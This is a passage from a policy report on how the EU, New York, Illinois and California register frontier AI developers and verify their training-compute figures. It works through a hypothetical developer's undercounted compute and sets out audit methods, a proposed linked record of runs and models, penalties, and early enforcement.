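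Respondents also have different incentives when they answer a statistical agency than when they answer a regulator. Under the United Nations' principles for official statistics, agencies may use data about individual businesses only for statistics, and they do not pass it back to tax offices. A group therefore gains almost nothing by telling a profiler that its laboratory is autonomous. If the same answer kept the parent's revenue out of a regulator's test, the laboratory could avoid having to publish a safety framework and facing million-dollar fines. Insee admits that only the group can reliably tell it how autonomous the group's parts are, which makes autonomy a bad criterion for a reporting duty. Outsiders can check location, dates and ownership more easily.

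Statistical agencies warn against using their categories for legal purposes. In a leaflet on France's revised activity codes, Insee (2025) explains that a code cannot by itself create rights or duties, and that anyone who uses it for something other than statistics is responsible for that use. A company could challenge a legal decision that relied only on its activity code.

Statistics can also arrive much later than a regulator needs them. Eurostat's *Quality report on European statistical business registers* (2026) assesses register data for 2022 and 2023. An AI provider that expects to pass the EU's 10^25 threshold, by contrast, has two weeks to notify the European Commission.

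One advantage for a regulator is that there are few frontier developers. Insee can profile only a small fraction of French groups by hand, but an office responsible for ten or twenty developers could profile all of them and repeat the work after every large acquisition. It would need the legal power to demand contracts, payrolls and computing invoices, because a developer that could gain from the result has little reason to honour a voluntary agreement.

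## Registration, records and audit

AI regulators currently get much less information than a statistician who profiles a company, who can ask for its accounts, its staffing and the names of its suppliers. In New York and Illinois, developers decide for themselves whether they are above the thresholds, and those above them don't have to file the compute figure behind that decision.

### What developers have to file

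| Jurisdiction | Filing | Who files | When | Compute figure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | notification | provider of a model expected to exceed 10^25 FLOP | within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it | yes |
| New York | disclosure statement | large frontier developer | by 1 January 2027, then at least every two years | no |
| Illinois | disclosure statement | large frontier developer | from 1 January 2027, then at least every year | no |
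| California | no registration | | | |

An EU notification concerns one model, so a provider with three models above the threshold files three times. The deadline can fall well before training starts. If a company approves a run of 2×10^25 FLOP on 1 March, on a literal reading it must notify by 15 March, even if the run starts in June. The provider gives its estimate to two significant figures and explains its method. This rounding is precise enough for the EU's threshold but may not help an American regulator. A total of 1.04×10^26 would be reported as 1.0×10^26, so the regulator couldn't tell from the figure whether the model is above the state laws' cut-off.

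New York's statement covers the whole developer, however many models it has. The state's new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), part of the Department of Financial Services, opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The developer must give every name it does business under, its main address, its New York offices, three contacts and its owners. It must also renew the statement early if the information changes materially.

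The New York State Senate's text requires a private developer to list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or who did in the preceding five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold is 50%. The first rule applies if the developer or its ultimate parent is private, and the second if either is publicly traded, so a private developer with a publicly traded parent meets both conditions. If the parent owns 60% and the founder 10%, the first rule requires the developer to list both, and the second only the parent.

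Neither list is enough to check whether a developer meets the revenue test. A publicly traded developer whose largest shareholder has 48% names nobody, although a stake of that size can amount to control under accounting rules. The lists also cover only owners, while the revenue test counts the revenue of subsidiaries and sister companies. If an investment fund controls both a laboratory and a supermarket chain, the laboratory's statement names the fund but not the chain.

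A more serious problem is that only large frontier developers file. A laboratory that wrongly estimates its model's training compute at 9.6×10^25 operations, or its group's revenue at $480 million, files no statement, so DIGIT has nothing to check. National Law Review advises developers to record their computing assumptions in the memorandum explaining whether the law covers them. An investigator should ask for that memorandum first, but the law doesn't require anyone to write one.

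The transparency reports that accompany new models won't fill the gap, because they don't have to state training compute. They cover matters such as release date, languages and intended uses, and those from large developers also include risk assessments. The law firm Wiley notes that a developer can include the required information in a longer document such as a system card.

DIGIT can charge $1,000 for each day that a developer fails to file or to correct false information, or $365,000 a year. That is less than 0.1% of revenue for the smallest company that counts as large. The penalty clause applies to anyone who operates a "large frontier model", but the act never defines that term. The Illinois General Assembly's engrossed text repeats this drafting slip. A court would probably read the term as a frontier model belonging to a large frontier developer.

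Registered developers also pay for the supervision. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* reports that the state budgeted $10.4 million to implement the act. If ten developers shared that equally, each would pay $1.04 million, nearly three times the penalty for a year without a statement. DIGIT can also recover the unpaid share, so a developer caught off the register wouldn't save money.

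New York and Illinois must each publish a list of the developers that have filed. The AI Act instead requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Readers who want to match a developer on New York's list with its models will therefore need other sources.

### What the Illinois audits cover

Illinois requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first becomes large, whichever is later. The Paypers lists the audit requirement as the main difference from the laws in New York and California.

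The auditor and the developer must not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have experience working with experts in frontier model safety. The auditor's report describes whether the developer has "substantially complied", any material deviations, the developer's internal controls, and the methods and information the auditor used.

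The bill does not expressly require the auditor to check the compute count. The audit covers "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning the section on safety frameworks, transparency reports, risk summaries and public statements. The definitions, the disclosure statement and the duty to report incidents are in other sections.

An auditor would still have good reason to check the count. The developer must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model it deploys, so the auditor needs to know which models are frontier models to tell whether a report is missing. Suppose a large developer has one model at 3×10^26 operations and another that it puts at 9.6×10^25. An auditor who checks only the first model's report could miss that the second was undercounted and should have had one too. The bill entitles the auditor to all materials reasonably necessary for the work,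 which should include the records behind the lower figure.

This doesn't help if the second model is the developer's only large one, because the developer then doesn't regard itself as covered and never hires an auditor. The state would need to investigate such developers itself, perhaps starting with outside estimates of their training compute.

### Testing a compute figure

The audit procedure described here is the author's own, and its figures are hypothetical. Five kinds of evidence are useful, and each has gaps.

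| Evidence | Who holds it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts | the developer and its financial auditor | computing that an investor supplies free of charge |
| Bills for chip-hours | the cloud company and the developer | chips the developer owns, how hard the chips worked, and for which model |
| Job logs | the developer, sometimes the cloud company | work on undisclosed clusters, and entries that someone has deleted or relabelled |
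| Parameters and tokens | the developer | generated answers, and earlier training behind borrowed weights |
| Power records | the data centre and its electricity supplier | which customer or model used the power |

A developer called Tern reports that its model took 9.6×10^25 operations to train, just below the state cut-off. The model is dense, with 500 billion parameters, and Tern trained it on 25,000 rented chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second. Tern's clusters actually did the following work.

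| Work | Operations | Utilisation | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 9.0×10^25 | 40% | 62.5 million |
| Training on answers | 0.6×10^25 | 40% | 4.2 million |
| Generating those answers | 0.8×10^25 | 10% | 22.2 million |
| Experiments, tests and idle time | outside the total | | 11.1 million |
| Total | 10.4×10^25 | | 100 million |

The auditor first checks Tern's accounts to find out whether it has disclosed all its computing. Tern hands over invoices from two cloud companies for $100 million, but its accounts show payments of $130 million to three. At $1 per chip-hour, the other $30 million could have bought another 30 million chip-hours. Tern says the third company runs its chatbot, and the auditor asks that company to confirm this.

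The auditor then compares the bills with the job logs, in which the cluster software records which jobs ran, on how many chips and for how long. Tern's reported figure accounts for 66.7 million of the 100 million chip-hours, and the experiments, tests and idle time account for 11.1 million. The remaining 22.2 million went into generating answers for reinforcement learning, which Tern had left out. Because of its low utilisation, this work makes up 22% of the bill but only 8% of the operations, so bills are a good way to detect this omission.

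A recalculation from the model's design gives a more exact figure for pre-training. At two bytes per parameter, the weights should fill a file of about one terabyte, so the auditor can check the parameter count from the file. The training log shows two million steps of 15 million tokens each, or 30 trillion tokens. The short formula then gives

6 × 5×10^11 × 3×10^13 = 9.0×10^25.

The auditor should also check that the run started from scratch. An untrained language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives each token roughly equal probability, so its loss begins near the natural logarithm of 100,000, about 11.5. If the logged loss begins at 2.5, Tern started from already-trained weights, and the computation used to train them is missing from the log.

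Power records are more useful for ruling out a large run than for proving one. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, Tern's pre-training used 87.5 gigawatt-hours. At peak speed, the chips could have performed 2.25×10^26 operations in that time, so the meter readings fit both Tern's figure and one twice as high. But if the site had used only 30 gigawatt-hours, it could have performed at most 7.7×10^25 operations. Those limits assume 16-bit arithmetic and would double with 8-bit.

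A more expensive test is to repeat part of the training. Developers regularly save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. Suppose Tern has divided its run into 1,000 equal intervals this way. The auditor picks ten at random, trains from the checkpoint at the start of each, and compares the result with the one at the end. If Tern had hidden extra training in 200 of the intervals, the chance of picking at least one of them would be

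1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89.

Rerunning ten intervals, or 1% of the run, would cost about $625,000. The auditor needs the original data in the original order. Even then, the weights may not match exactly, because rounding errors depend on the order in which a large cluster adds numbers. Somebody therefore has to decide how large a difference is normal.

Tern's corrected total is 1.04×10^26. This is close to the cut-off, but the true total is probably a little higher because the short formula leaves out some of the computation.

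Evidence from outsiders is harder to falsify, but an Illinois auditor has no power under the bill to demand it from a cloud company or an electricity supplier. A developer could solve this by including audit access in its cloud contracts. The cloud company may also not be entirely independent of the developer. Microsoft, for instance, supplies computing to OpenAI and owns part of it.

### A record that links developer, run, model and deployment

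Tern's auditor had to work out which jobs belonged to which model. A permanent record could make this much easier. The minimum record described below is the author's own proposal, and no current law requires it. It builds on the list of runs suggested earlier and gives an identity number to every developer, training run, model and deployment. A deployment is one channel through which people get a model, such as an app or a download.

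| Record | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Developer | legal name, controlling persons, group revenue in the last calendar year |
| Run | developer, dates, operations by type of work, method of estimation, earlier runs whose weights it used, models whose outputs it used |
| Model | the last run behind its weights, and a fingerprint of the weights file |
| Deployment | model, company supplying it, channel, countries, start and end dates |

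The fingerprint is a short code that a standard program computes from a file, and any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. A regulator can compare fingerprints to check that the model on sale is the one it tested. Storing the same weights with fewer bits also changes the fingerprint, so a model may need several.

Tern's entries for 2027 would look like this, with operations in units of 10^25.

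| Number | Entry |
|---|---|
| D1 | Tern, group revenue of $620 million in 2026 |
| R1 | by D1, January to April, 9.0, no earlier weights |
| R2 | by D1, April to June, 1.4, from the weights of R1 |
| M1 | final weights of R2 |
| R3 | by D1, July, 0.4, no earlier weights, trained on the outputs of M1 |
| M2 | final weights of R3 |
| P1 | M1, chatbot, United States, from 1 July |
| P2 | M2, downloadable weights, worldwide, from 1 August |

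M1's total is 9.0 + 1.4 = 10.4, so it is a frontier model under the state laws and would need a notification if Tern intended to release it in the EU. M2's total is 0.4, including the text that M1 generated for it, so it is below both cut-offs. But the Commission can see from M2's entry that a small model on the European market was trained on text from a much larger one that isn't on that market, which it might not find out under current rules.

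If a larger company buys Tern, only D1 changes. If another company downloads M2 and trains it further, that company gets its own developer number and adds a run that starts from R3. It could also look up M2's training compute, which it needs for the EU's one-third test.

A developer can enter false figures in such a record or leave out a run. Cloud companies could make this harder by printing the run number on every invoice. An auditor could then look for chip-hours without a run number and ask the developer to explain them.

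### Late and wrong figures

Suppose Tern's total passes 10^26 on 27 May 2027, but Tern discovers this only in late August and files its disclosure statement with New York on 4 September. Even if the duty to file began only on 27 May, the statement is 100 days late, so DIGIT could charge Tern $100,000 after a hearing. The attorney general's penalties are separate, as National Law Review explains. Tern also released M1 without a transparency report and had no published safety framework. If a court treated these as two violations, the maximum penalty for them would be $4 million.

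The act doesn't clearly excuse Tern for an honest mistake. Its exception for reasonable statements made in good faith covers misleading statements about risk, not missing documents. A developer may amend an incident report when it learns more, but the act sets out no procedure for a company that discovers late that the law covers it, which gives such a company some reason to keep quiet. Allowing the company perhaps 30 days to correct the figure and file without a penalty, provided it had kept proper records, would remove much of that incentive.

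The EU is more forgiving about the figure itself and accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. But the AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for deliberately or carelessly giving incorrect information in reply to a formal request.

A register should keep the old figure beside the corrected one, with the date and reason for the change. If the register replaced Tern's 9.6 with 10.4, nobody could later tell why Tern had no transparency report in July.

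### Keeping records and keeping them confidential

In New York and Illinois, a developer can redact trade secrets and security details from what it publishes. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted information for five years. Neither text requires it to keep job logs, invoices or checkpoints. If a developer deletes its logs after three months, an auditor who arrives a year later has only the invoices and the developer's summary. Requiring developers to keep logs for five years would add little to storage costs, because logs are tiny compared with the model's weights. Checkpoints are much larger, so keeping a sample may be enough.

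Illinois lets the auditor see unredacted documents, but the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions are reasonable for model weights, but for job logs they mean the auditor needs a computer on site to add up a huge number of entries, and a second auditor can't easily check the first one's work. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit report and a summary within 30 days, and must keep the full report for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus five years.

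New York exempts incident reports and risk summaries from its public-records law, but not disclosure statements, and the clause on the public list excludes only contact details. The names of a private company's owners may therefore become public. If DIGIT added training compute to the statement, it would have to decide whether that figure could become public too. It could publish a broad range, such as 10^26 to 10^27, and keep the exact total confidential.

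### Enforcement so far

New York's act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the state is still hiring the people who will enforce it. On 17 November 2026, Attorney General Letitia James announced a unit for AI cases, which will lead her office's enforcement of the act, according to Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). According to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026), the attorney general can sue over missing reports and misleading statements, while DIGIT runs the register and can impose penalties for faulty disclosure statements and unpaid fees.

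It is less clear how the state would act against a company that never registers, and The Paypers reports that a spokesperson declined to explain. The state has also opened a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital, that will help DIGIT review safety frameworks and will evaluate AI systems independently. However, reviewing a framework does not check the figure that determines which companies need one.

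Other states have so far relied mainly on general consumer protection law, according to Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). The cases it describes involve harmful chatbot conversations and AI agents that intruded on other companies' websites, and none involves a developer that miscounted its computation.

Employees may be the most likely source of the first such case. In September 2026 the New York attorney general's office urged AI workers to report dangerous and potentially illegal activity. But the main whistleblower protections in the Illinois bill cover only staff who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineer who schedules jobs on the cluster and the accountant who pays the cloud bill know most about the compute count, and they would usually have to rely on Illinois's general whistleblower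 law.

### Revising the definitions

| What might change | Who proposes it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU threshold of 10^25 | European Commission | the Commission, unless the Parliament or Council objects |
| EU guidelines, including what counts | European Commission | European Commission |
| California's definitions | Department of Technology, by 1 January 2027 and then every year | legislature |
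| New York's definitions | DIGIT, from 1 January 2028 and then every year | legislature |
| Illinois's definitions | the state's emergency management agency, from 1 January 2029 and then every year | legislature |

The EU can act fastest. To change the threshold, the Commission adopts a delegated act. The Parliament and the Council then have three months to object, and either can extend that period by another three months. The list of activities that count towards the compute total appears only in the guidelines, which the Commission can rewrite without that procedure.

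California's statute gives its Department of Technology the most useful instructions. When the department recommends changes to the definitions, it must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how complicated that is to work out, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A revenue test meets all three criteria fairly well, but a compute total that includes privately generated text is hard for outsiders to verify. New York and Illinois ask for recommendations but don't list such criteria.

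DIGIT may not need to wait for the legislature. It could use its rule-making power to require large developers to report their training compute, perhaps including totals for models somewhat below the cut-off.

If the three states revise their definitions separately, the same model could have a different total in each. A developer that had stored only its final figure would need to reconstruct the work behind it. With the linked record, a regulator could recalculate the totals itself, much as Insee recalculated its 2016 figures. For example, if a new rule counted a teacher model's training, M2's total would rise from 0.4 to 10.8 units, which is above 10^26 operations.

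A revision to the compute threshold also needs an earliest training date for the models it covers. California and New York define a frontier developer as anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, with no time limit. If either state lowered the threshold to 5×10^25 operations, a company that trained a model with 6×10^25 operations in 2025 would become a frontier developer on the day the change took effect, even if it had retired the model and deleted the logs.
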